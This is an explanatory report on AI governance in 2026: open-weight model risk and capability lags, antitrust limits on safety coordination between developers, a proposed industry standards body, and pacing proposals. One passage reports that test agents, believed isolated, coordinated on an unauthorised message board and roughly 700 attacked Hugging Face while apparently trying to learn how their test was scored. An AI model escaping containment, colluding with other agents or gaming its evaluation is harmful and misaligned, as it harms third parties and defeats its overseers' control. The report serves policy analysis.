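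Some critics think this is reason enough not to release the weights of sufficiently powerful models. Björkegren quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who called open-sourcing "just sheer catastrophe". Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist of OpenAI, expected it to become "completely obvious" within a few years that open-sourcing powerful AI is unwise.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued more narrowly that sufficiently capable open-weight models could help people use publicly available information to develop biological weapons. Anthropic declined to sign Huang's letter. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI executives have also been skeptical of open weights, although OpenAI released gpt-oss. Both companies earn their money by selling access to closed models, so they have a commercial interest in opposing Nvidia's position.

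Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks Delangue's argument about defence is overstated. He told The Next Web that a criminal group can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. This is a good objection for organisations with old software and few security staff, but a weaker one for a technology company such as Hugging Face, which was able to use an open model during the attack.

American policy has so far favoured release. The White House's plan for voluntary reviews of advanced models exempted open ones, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

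### Marginal risk and the Firefox attacks

People who agree that an open model could help a criminal can still disagree about how much difference its release makes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the group's researchers used GLM 5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. The attacks worked against six Firefox releases, needed only one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 each to develop.

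The marginal risk of releasing GLM 5.3 is the harm from such attacks minus the harm that would have happened anyway. Skilled attackers already study published fixes to find the flaws they repair. Some criminals might get similar help from a closed model despite its safeguards, and others could use an older open-weight model.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 criminals want to carry out such an attack. Without GLM 5.3, 50 could do it on their own, another 150 could do it with a closed model, and another 100 with an older open one, for a total of 300. If 400 can do it once GLM 5.3 is available, the release adds 100 potential attackers. If closed models had better safeguards, so that only 50 could do it with a closed model instead of 150, the release would add 200, even though GLM 5.3 itself is the same.

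Nobody has reliable figures of this kind. Epoch measured what the model could do and what it cost, but criminals don't report which tools they used or what they would have done without them. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, could also reduce the harm by delivering fixes faster or using AI to find flaws before attackers do. It would then be hard to tell how accurate the original estimate was.

The order of releases also complicates the marginal-risk test. In the first example, all the open models together raise the number of capable criminals from 200 to 400. But once GLM 5.3 is out, another developer can release an equally capable model and truthfully claim that it adds no capable criminals. If each developer counts only its own contribution, each can call its release harmless while the total doubles. A government using the test would therefore have to assess a series of releases together, as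 well as each one individually.

### How far open models lag behind

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were, on average, four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026. The average from January 2023 to October 2025 was three months.

For each day of the period, Epoch compared the best open model available with the best closed models of earlier dates. The lag was the time since the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The scores are uncertain, so Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of repeated estimates. When Epoch required the open model's main score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, between GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5).

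Other estimates vary with the kind of test:

| What the estimate covers | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| General capability, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months, or 6 with the stricter requirement |
| Cyber tasks, July 2026 (AISI) | 4–7 months |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, September 2026 (Epoch AI) | About 7 months |
| Cyber tasks, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months |

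AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched a closed model that was five months older. AISI also tested the models on attacks on simulated company networks, including one with 32 steps that it thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. On these attacks, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

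V4-Pro did worse than AISI's summary of "4 to 7 months" suggests. In the 32-step attack, it scored below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models for cyberattacks even when it came out. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few of these simulations and none include active defenders. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months in 2025, so open models appeared to be catching up on cyber tasks by July 2026. Epoch's later figure is near the top of AISI's range.

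All these numbers could be too low. Epoch says open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers work harder to improve scores on the public tests. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* estimated that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. It also noted that private tests might exaggerate the gap, because researchers often run Chinese models through other companies' services, which may reduce the models' quality. Closed developers don't release everything they build, so the true frontier may be further ahead than any public comparison can show.

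### What a short lag does to secrecy and safeguards

A lag of four to six months is about as long as DeepMind's embargo on "strategic" papers. A company that keeps its methods secret can therefore expect to lead open models by only months, unless it keeps finding new methods. Even a few months can be worth a lot. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annual revenue rate at more than $65 billion in August 2026, and four months of revenue at that rate is about $22 billion.

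Secrecy may still be useful despite the short lag, which might be even shorter if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic published their methods. Some open developers may also owe part of their progress to adversarial distillation. If so, closed developers could lengthen their lead by protecting their models' outputs, even without hiding more research.

Safeguards on closed models have a similar time limit. Suppose Google prevents Gemini from helping with a kind of cyberattack. If an open model can help with the same kind of attack six months later, the safeguard has delayed the danger by six months. AISI describes this delay as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards.

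How much that time helps depends on the danger. A software company can often fix a flaw and send out the update within weeks, so a six-month warning could prevent most of the harm. Developing and stockpiling a vaccine usually takes much longer, so a short delay is less reassuring for the biological weapons that worry Amodei. AISI also cautions that its cyber results can't support conclusions about other abilities.

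Past lags may also be a poor guide to future ones. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in cyberattack ability that AISI had seen. If the lag stayed at four to seven months, open models would match them between August and November. But a joint British and American test found that Kimi K3 was still far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The test also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block those tasks, so if a later open model catches up, its safeguards may not stop attackers from using it.

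When the lag is short, the exceptions for less careful competitors in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks also matter more, because an open-weight model could trigger them within months of each new closed model. The argument for relaxing safeguards would then be reasonable for the older closed model, which criminals could replace with a free download, but not for the company's newest model, which would still be more capable than anything criminals could get elsewhere.

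## Competition law and agreements between rival developers

A company can release a model's weights without asking its competitors. Competition law becomes relevant when rivals agree to do something, such as exchange jailbreaks or delay their next models. American competition law, also called antitrust law, treats these two kinds of agreement very differently.

### What counts as an illegal agreement

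Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law from 1890, bans every "contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" that restrains trade. Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court has long applied the ban only to unreasonable restraints, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains.

An agreement needs at least two independent companies, but an informal understanding between them is enough. A company that decides by itself to slow down has not agreed to anything, even if its rivals notice and slow down too. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must give facts that suggest an agreement to bring a case, and that similar behavior by competitors is not enough by itself.

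In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can keep to a safe pace because each watches the other. This is probably legal if they only watch, but the same restraint could be illegal if their chief executives first agree on the pace in a phone call.

Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement "per se", meaning without examining their effects. These include agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or limit output, and good intentions are no defence. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes how well-meaning AI companies could break these rules. They might agree not to sell their safest models below a certain price, so that each could afford more safety research. Or one company might take business customers and the other consumers, to avoid duplicating work.

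Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm to it. Safety may not count as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had barred engineers from bidding against each other on price, and argued that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for the public, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A court could give the same answer to companies that say racing makes AI unsafe.

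Safety has a better chance of justifying an agreement between rivals if it improves the product or makes the market possible. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court did not automatically condemn an agreement between colleges that limited televised football, because sports teams can't compete without some common rules. It still found the agreement illegal after weighing its effects.

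The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce these rules, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. State governments, businesses and customers can also sue, and private plaintiffs bring most of the cases. A private plaintiff who wins normally receives three times the proven loss, so a company has to worry about lawsuits even if the government approves of its conduct.

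### Why an exchange of information can be illegal

Competitors can break Section 1 by exchanging information even if they never promise to do anything with it. In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes told each other, on request, the latest prices they had quoted to particular customers. They hadn't promised to keep to those prices, but the Supreme Court held the exchange illegal because it tended to make prices more uniform.

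For an AI company, a release date or a pricing plan is similarly sensitive. If Google knew that OpenAI would release nothing important for six months, it could take longer over its own next model or charge more for the current one. Felstead points out that access to a competitor's unreleased model raises this problem even if nobody discusses business, because a tester may work out what the competitor is about to sell. The 2025 exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic largely avoided the problem by using models already on sale, but Elon Musk's proposal for rivals to test each other's models before release would raise it again.

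Sharing a jailbreak reveals much less about a company's plans. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyberthreat information was unlikely to raise antitrust problems. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the statement covered technical material such as signs of an attack and defensive measures, not prices, costs, customers or strategic plans.

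### Five kinds of cooperation, from lowest to highest risk

No court appears to have ruled on any of the following arrangements between AI developers. The order is therefore an estimate, based on how courts have treated similar agreements in other industries.

| Cooperation | Likely treatment | What would add to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability reports | Very probably lawful | Including prices, customers or release dates |
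| Shared tests | Probably lawful under the rule of reason | Giving rivals access to unreleased models |
| Joint standards | Often lawful under the rule of reason | Requirements that keep smaller companies out |
| A common release delay | Could be illegal outright | No objective trigger or end date |
| An agreed slowdown | Most likely to be illegal outright | Direct limits on computing power or training |

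Standards are riskier than tests because a standard may determine who can sell, while a company can use a test result however it likes. Suppose the largest developers agree that every safe model needs a review costing $20 million. Google could easily afford this, but it might put a start-up out of business, even if a cheaper review would find the same faults. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) warned of a "long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards and justifying them as safety measures.

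A joint release delay is somewhat easier to defend than a general slowdown, because companies can tie it to one dangerous ability and end it once they have a remedy. Both still restrict output, which the Supreme Court called a "paradigmatic" restraint of trade in the NCAA case. Holland & Knight doubt that any safety argument could justify an agreement whose only purpose is to restrict output. They think a court would view companies more favorably if they invested in safety research together but decided independently how fast to develop.

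The form of an agreement can matter as much as its purpose. Felstead examines a 2023 proposal by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett for "coordinated pausing". When a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models until adequate precautions are in place. Alaga and Schuett described four ways to arrange this, with quite different legal risks:

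- **Voluntary pauses.** Each company decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure. The risk is low because there is no agreement.
- **A contract between developers.** The companies promise each other to pause. A court could well condemn this outright.
- **A shared auditor.** Each company makes a separate agreement with the same auditor, who tells all of them to pause when one model fails. One company's failure still stops another's work, but an independent auditor with objective tests gives the companies a better argument for the rule of reason.
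- **A legal requirement.** A law orders the pause. Companies that obey it don't violate antitrust law.

A statute could therefore require a pause that might be illegal if developers agreed to it by private contract. A government that wants developers to slow down has a much simpler legal route than the developers do.

OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. This promise could cause difficulties under competition law. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist the other project without that project's consent, and Felstead thinks the resulting deal might count as an agreement to limit output. He also finds the charter's conditions so vague that OpenAI may never have to act on the promise.

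### Protection that companies can already use

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research ventures instead of condemning them outright. Companies that notify the Justice Department and the FTC of their venture also owe only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. If customers proved losses of $50 million, the companies would owe $50 million instead of $150 million.

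Felstead thinks the act would probably cover rivals that design safety tests together or exchange technical benchmarks. The act does not cover agreements that divide a market or restrict the sale of a product, and it generally excludes exchanges about prices and costs unless the research reasonably requires them. A research venture also needs a contract to qualify, so the act may not cover informal cooperation between engineers.

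Congress extended the act to standards organisations in 2004. That protection covers the organisation but not the companies that take part in it, which limits its value to developers writing a standard together.

Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. They describe their plan, and the department may tell them whether it currently intends to challenge it. The FTC offers advisory opinions. These are probably the most practical routes for a specific project, such as testing unreleased models, because the companies can describe exactly who would see what. A customer could still sue, although a court may find agency guidance persuasive, according to Mondaq.

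Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, companies don't violate antitrust law by exchanging defensive measures or signs of an attack for cybersecurity purposes. A warning about stolen model weights would fit this exemption better than a warning about a jailbreak.

In December 2024, the agencies withdrew their broader guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. Those guidelines had offered "safety zones", for example when the companies' combined market share was 20% or less, or when at least three other independent research efforts could substitute for theirs. The largest AI developers together would probably have been too big to benefit. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, was one of two commissioners who opposed the withdrawal.

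### Felstead's proposed safeguards

Felstead wants new guidelines that either exempt joint safety research or apply the rule of reason to it. He also supports a draft bill from the Law Reform Institute that would create an exemption for serious risks from AI models, based on the one for cybersecurity. The exemption would protect companies only when they share information or assistance to prevent, investigate or reduce such a risk. The institute also proposes letting the agencies ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct that the exemption would otherwise allow.

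His bolder proposal would amend the 1993 act to permit pauses, but only when companies can show that a pause is linked to a specific risk, such as a newly discovered vulnerability. The companies would have to agree on the pause through a transparent process that sets a time limit and allows review.

These conditions would make it harder to disguise an ordinary cartel as a safety measure. Their weak point is the decision about when a danger justifies a pause, because companies can have commercial reasons to want one. A company that has fallen behind benefits if its rival's new ability is judged dangerous, and the companies together may prefer a pause because it saves them money. An independent auditor would help, provided the companies couldn't choose one who always agreed with them. Felstead's proposal on sharing information is easier to defend, because companies can exchange warnings without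 limiting what anyone may build.

### How European law differs

The European Union's main rule on agreements between competitors is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements, so a company can be liable after receiving a rival's confidential plans, even if it promised nothing in return. The article's examples of illegal conduct include limiting "technical development", and an agreement between rivals to slow AI development would fit that example fairly closely.

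In the EU, companies can defend an agreement by showing that it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes only necessary restrictions and leaves real competition in the market. They must meet all four conditions. American law does not allow this defence for agreements it condemns outright. The EU also has a separate regulation that automatically exempts many joint research projects. According to a passage that Felstead quotes from the regulation, such cooperation is most likely to bring progress when the companies contribute complementary skills or assets. For competitors, though, the automatic exemption normally requires a combined market share of no more than 25%.

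European regulators have already punished companies for holding back a technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. That agreement made the air dirtier. AI developers who agreed to slow down would say they were protecting the public, but they would have to prove it under the four conditions. A slowdown that included every leading developer might fail the condition that real competition must remain.

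### The dispute over a waiver

Companies had been uneasy about these rules for some time, and in 2024 Anthropic told a US government agency that regulators should issue guidance on what safety coordination the law allows. In April 2026, soon after Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were sharing information about copied models, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, declined to comment on that effort but said collaboration between AI companies was "certainly something that we monitor", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

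The argument became public on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace of AI development. He wrote that the government should mediate talks between companies "or at least enable" them, and that it would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" to do so.

Chris Lehane of OpenAI said three days later that his company, Anthropic and Google didn't need a waiver to talk about safety, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Lehane and Amodei disagree less than it seems, because Lehane was describing the safety talks already under way, while Amodei also wanted companies to coordinate on limits to development. In a footnote that Holland & Knight quote, Amodei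 acknowledged that some of this would require "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions".

Ferguson responded on the same day as Lehane. He said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, because the regulations could keep new competitors out. He also told the audience that the combination "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq. Ferguson said he was giving his personal opinion, and he didn't name Anthropic. A month earlier he had praised the competition between model developers that an agreed slowdown would threaten, calling it "pretty ferocious" and citing their almost weekly releases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026).

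Officials from the previous administration were also sceptical of an exemption. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, said there was "no AI exemption from laws already on the books". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said legitimate collaboration on safety and security needed no exemption because the law didn't prohibit it. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a small group of companies writing the rules under a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

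The Justice Department was more accommodating. Stanley Woodward, who then led its antitrust work, said on 17 September that the administration was considering updating the 2014 cybersecurity guidance to cover AI threats. He offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern but said none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which would go well beyond a waiver for certain conversations.

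The department does not appear to have published the updated guidance since then. Even if it did, the guidance could explain how the department will enforce the law but couldn't create an exemption that Congress hasn't passed. Informal encouragement from officials offers even less protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved of their scheme to support prices, and the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. Similarly, if a White House official hosted talks between AI companies about slowing down, the official's involvement couldn't protect the companies from a lawsuit.

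### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026) confirms the date. The plaintiffs want to represent paid subscribers across the country.

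The plaintiffs allege that the companies agreed to restrict output by slowing the development of better models, so subscribers would get less for their money. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the complaint alleges that most of the coordination happened on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis confirmed their agreement with Amodei. The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is close to the Supreme Court's reasoning in the engineers' case.

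Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs trace the coordination to July, when leading laboratories signed a statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. That pressure gives the companies a motive to agree, since none of them wanted to slow down alone. But the statement suggests that they hadn't yet agreed to slow down.

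*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. These are stronger evidence of an agreement than similar behaviour alone, because a court can infer an agreement when one competitor makes a proposal and others accept it. But supporting an idea in public is different from committing to it, and the reported statements don't specify how much anyone would slow down, for how long, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Amodei's request for a waiver also implies that he thought some of the coordination couldn't start without one. The case against Google may be weaker than the others, since Holland & Knight name only Altman and Musk as chief executives who joined the call that day.

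The plaintiffs would also have to show that an agreement, rather than each company's own judgment, slowed development. OpenAI had paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and the attack was a good reason to slow down whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's promise to bring in outside evaluators was likewise a decision it could make alone.

The alleged harm is hard to measure. A subscriber who pays $20 a month still receives the current model, so the loss would be the extra value of a better model that might have arrived sooner. Nobody knows when that model would have appeared, how good it would have been or whether the company would have charged more for it. The plaintiffs also accept that AI development needs to slow down for safety, according to Tom's Hardware. They object to companies arranging the slowdown collectively, which they call a "shortcut"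 that avoids individual accountability. That is a coherent legal position, but it makes it awkward to claim damages for slower progress.

No ruling in the case appears to have been reported since. If the court dismisses the case for lack of an agreement, it may never decide whether a real slowdown agreement would be illegal outright.

### What the law actually prevents

Evidence from practice suggests that competition law doesn't prevent most safety sharing. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results without a waiver. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged warnings under a written agreement since 2025. Felstead wants new protections, but even he thinks courts would probably uphold most safety collaboration if anyone challenged it. Miller, a practising antitrust lawyer, similarly argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*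 that companies have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests.

Legal uncertainty can still discourage cooperation that a court would allow. Members of a safety team gain little personally from sending a rival a useful warning, and the company lawyer who approves it may have to defend the decision years later. The risk also depends on what companies do with the information. If OpenAI tells Google about accounts that appear to be copying OpenAI's models, Google can investigate and decide for itself whether to block them. But if the companies agree not to serve a particular competitor, they may have organised an illegal boycott.

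Clearer guidance would deal with much of this uncertainty, and it has more support than an exemption. Most experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance, including quick answers to requests for review letters. The Chamber is a business lobby, but its contributors come from across the political spectrum and broadly agree with the officials of both administrations. One contributor feared that if agencies began weighing safety against competition, they would soon have to weigh every other social goal too. That is a reasonable objection to letting antitrust officials approve a slowdown, but it hardly applies to companies sharing information about a jailbreak.

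Competition law is an obstacle both to agreements on pace and to sharing the information needed to make them work. The best evidence that a rival was cheating would be its unreleased capabilities, training plans and expected release dates, which competitors have the most legal reason not to show each other. An independent auditor could check these without passing on the details, but a promise to pause on the auditor's instructions would still carry the risks that Felstead describes.

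## A common standards body and agreements on pace

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed an independent American body to test the most capable AI models, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic soon began planning their own version. By the end of November, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic also wanted common limits on how fast companies make their models more capable.

### Hassabis's proposal

Hassabis took the idea from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects them, and can fine or bar them from the business. Most firms that trade for the public have to join. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA and approves its rules.

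Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety* reports that Hassabis, in an essay posted on X, suggested creating a body that would be either a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation with federal oversight. It would cover any company whose models reached a certain level on technical benchmarks. At first, these companies would submit new models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test the models and keep its tests up to date, and developers would fix the weaknesses it found, before and after release.

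"Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a company could apparently hand over a model the day before launch. Hassabis also said little about what would follow a bad result. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, complained that there was no plan for what to do once a model proved dangerous. The complaint is slightly unfair, because Hassabis did want the body to be able to slow the whole industry if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). But a company that takes part voluntarily can leave when the body asks it to slow down, whereas a brokerage firm that leaves FINRA generally has to stop dealing with the public.

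Another critic, Eli Tyre, asked whether a company could escape review by never releasing a model and using it only to build stronger ones. Under the proposal as Hassabis described it, it probably could. Even a model that reaches the public may spend months inside the company first. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, reports that Amodei has said Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June. With a 30-day review before release, outsiders would have first seen that model in May.

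Rival developers still liked the idea. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed it and said everyone at the frontier now agreed that third parties should test AI systems. Voluntary tests shortly before release required fairly little of developers, which probably made the idea easier to support.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Working groups from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic met several times between July and mid-September, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). OpenAI publicly confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Chris Lehane had already written that OpenAI would help build voluntary standards "with or without government support". He said these should complement, not replace, mandatory federal safeguards.

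*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed a new regulator, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李). The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

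Both accounts rely on anonymous sources who spoke to The Information in September. According to those sources, the companies tentatively called their body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would have four main tasks:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
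- working out how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
- certifying independent auditors

The working group had not decided whether the Authority should also test models itself, or how it would divide the work with CAISI, the US government's centre for testing models. CAISI already does some of this testing, but some members doubted that it had enough resources for increasingly complex models and wanted to add to its tests. Two testers could be useful if they looked for different faults, but a company might come to prefer the more lenient one.

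The people under discussion for chief executive and chair included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who led President Biden's science office; and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. The possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, the head of METR, and Paul Christiano. The group had not yet approached everyone on the list. Barnes and Christiano know the subject extremely well, but both would have conflicts of interest. METR might want the Authority to certify it as an auditor, and Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation.

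Meta and many open-weight developers would probably not face the first round of evaluations, though the Authority's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The Authority would write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, so companies outside the working group could end up following rules they did not help write.

The planned body kept FINRA's structure but not its government supervision. The forecaster Peter Wildeford had warned in July that even Hassabis's version risked capture by the industry it was supposed to check, and would need a real government regulator above it. Nobody has explained what the Authority could do to a company that failed a test. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes set up a new organisation mainly to answer public concern. That worry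 seems fair, because the Forum already had the task of identifying best practices.

One news aggregator reported that the Authority formally launched in October, but none of the three companies appears to have confirmed this. At the end of November, OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, which suggests that a common body was not yet working effectively.

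### From shared tests to a shared pace

Hassabis published his proposal in the same week that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but two days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the attack didn't prompt the proposal. The attack did much to shift the discussion from tests to the pace of development.

OpenAI had been testing the agents' skill at cyberattacks and believed it had isolated them. METR, which investigated, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a board nobody had authorised, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. The attack happened during development, and a review shortly before release would often come too late to prevent a similar one. The attack also suggested that a leading developer did not fully understand what its own systems could do, which is a reason to spend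 longer studying each model before building the next.

Noahpinion's *should we pace ai self improvement* defines **pacing**, a term used in the industry, as intentionally slowing the development of AI capabilities to allow time for other precautions, such as better security at biology laboratories.

Dario Amodei argued for pacing AI development in an essay on 12 September. Its sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), summarises his three steps. First, companies would admit **embedded evaluators**, outsiders with nearly the same access as employees. Second, democratic governments and the industry would together govern the pace of development. Third, the United States would seek safety agreements with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone.

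Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also backed the essay, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Hassabis wrote that "the details need working through, but the direction is correct". He made no promises in that post.

The proposal to put evaluators inside companies has at least led to some action. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with them, and thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has announced it will allow some form of them. An evaluator inside a company can see a model months before its release, which answers much of Tyre's objection. But the company still chooses whether to let the evaluator in, and could presumably end the arrangement.

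### The White House accord and the Paris call

President Trump called the fears about AI "a hoax" on 14 September. Two weeks later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary, describes the accord as a 308-word document with four layers of control. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models' capabilities during training and use, give an internal team the power to verify its controls, hire an independent outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the process.

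The accord is voluntary and has no deadlines, named auditors or penalties. None of its four layers limits how fast a company develops AI, so it is closer to Hassabis's proposal than to Amodei's essay. Most of the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined did not even mention internal audits, so an outside auditor would be a real change for some companies if it were free to publish unfavourable findings. AI Central therefore goes a bit too far when it dismisses the accord on the grounds that every signatory already does all four things.

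In November, companies agreed to a more demanding text, the Paris call for AI safety and security. They committed to permit some independent testing, give early warnings, shut down systems when things go wrong, disclose their models' capabilities and risks, and follow common technical standards. The Canadian technology site BetaKit reported that six countries and ten companies had backed it, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, but that Google, Meta, the United States and China had not.

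Google signed the accord that asked for internal controls and an auditor, but did not sign the one under which companies promise to switch their systems off. The second accord was still open to new signatures, and BetaKit gives no reason for Google's absence. Google may have disliked a particular clause or preferred to deal with its own government. It is also unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

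### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed on 30 November

Amodei's second essay turned his earlier steps into five principles for a law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out in detail:

- **Risk assessments.** Developers assess a model before training it and before using it internally, as well as before release. They disclose serious incidents.
- **Tests and audits.** A government agency or licensed third party tests the model. The authorities can block its release, training or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
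- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders check the company's safety work with access close to an employee's.
- **A waiting period.** A developer waits about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and an agency can extend the wait.
- **Standards that rise with capability.** The authorities can stop training or deployment if a model's safeguards fall short of what its abilities require.

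Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum, so that states could be stricter in many areas, and he would leave companies liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they had followed the rules. His law would close most of the gaps in the July proposal:

| | Hassabis, July | Planned Standards Authority, September | Amodei, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Voluntary at first, with federal oversight | Voluntary, run by the industry | Federal law |
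| Time of review | Up to 30 days before release | Before release | Before training, internal use and release |
| After a bad result | Developer fixes weaknesses | Not explained | Authorities can stop the model |
| Power over pace | Could coordinate a slowdown | None reported | Waiting period and power to halt training |

The waiting period is meant to prevent full **recursive self-improvement**, in which AI builds its own successor without human involvement. Amodei thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away.

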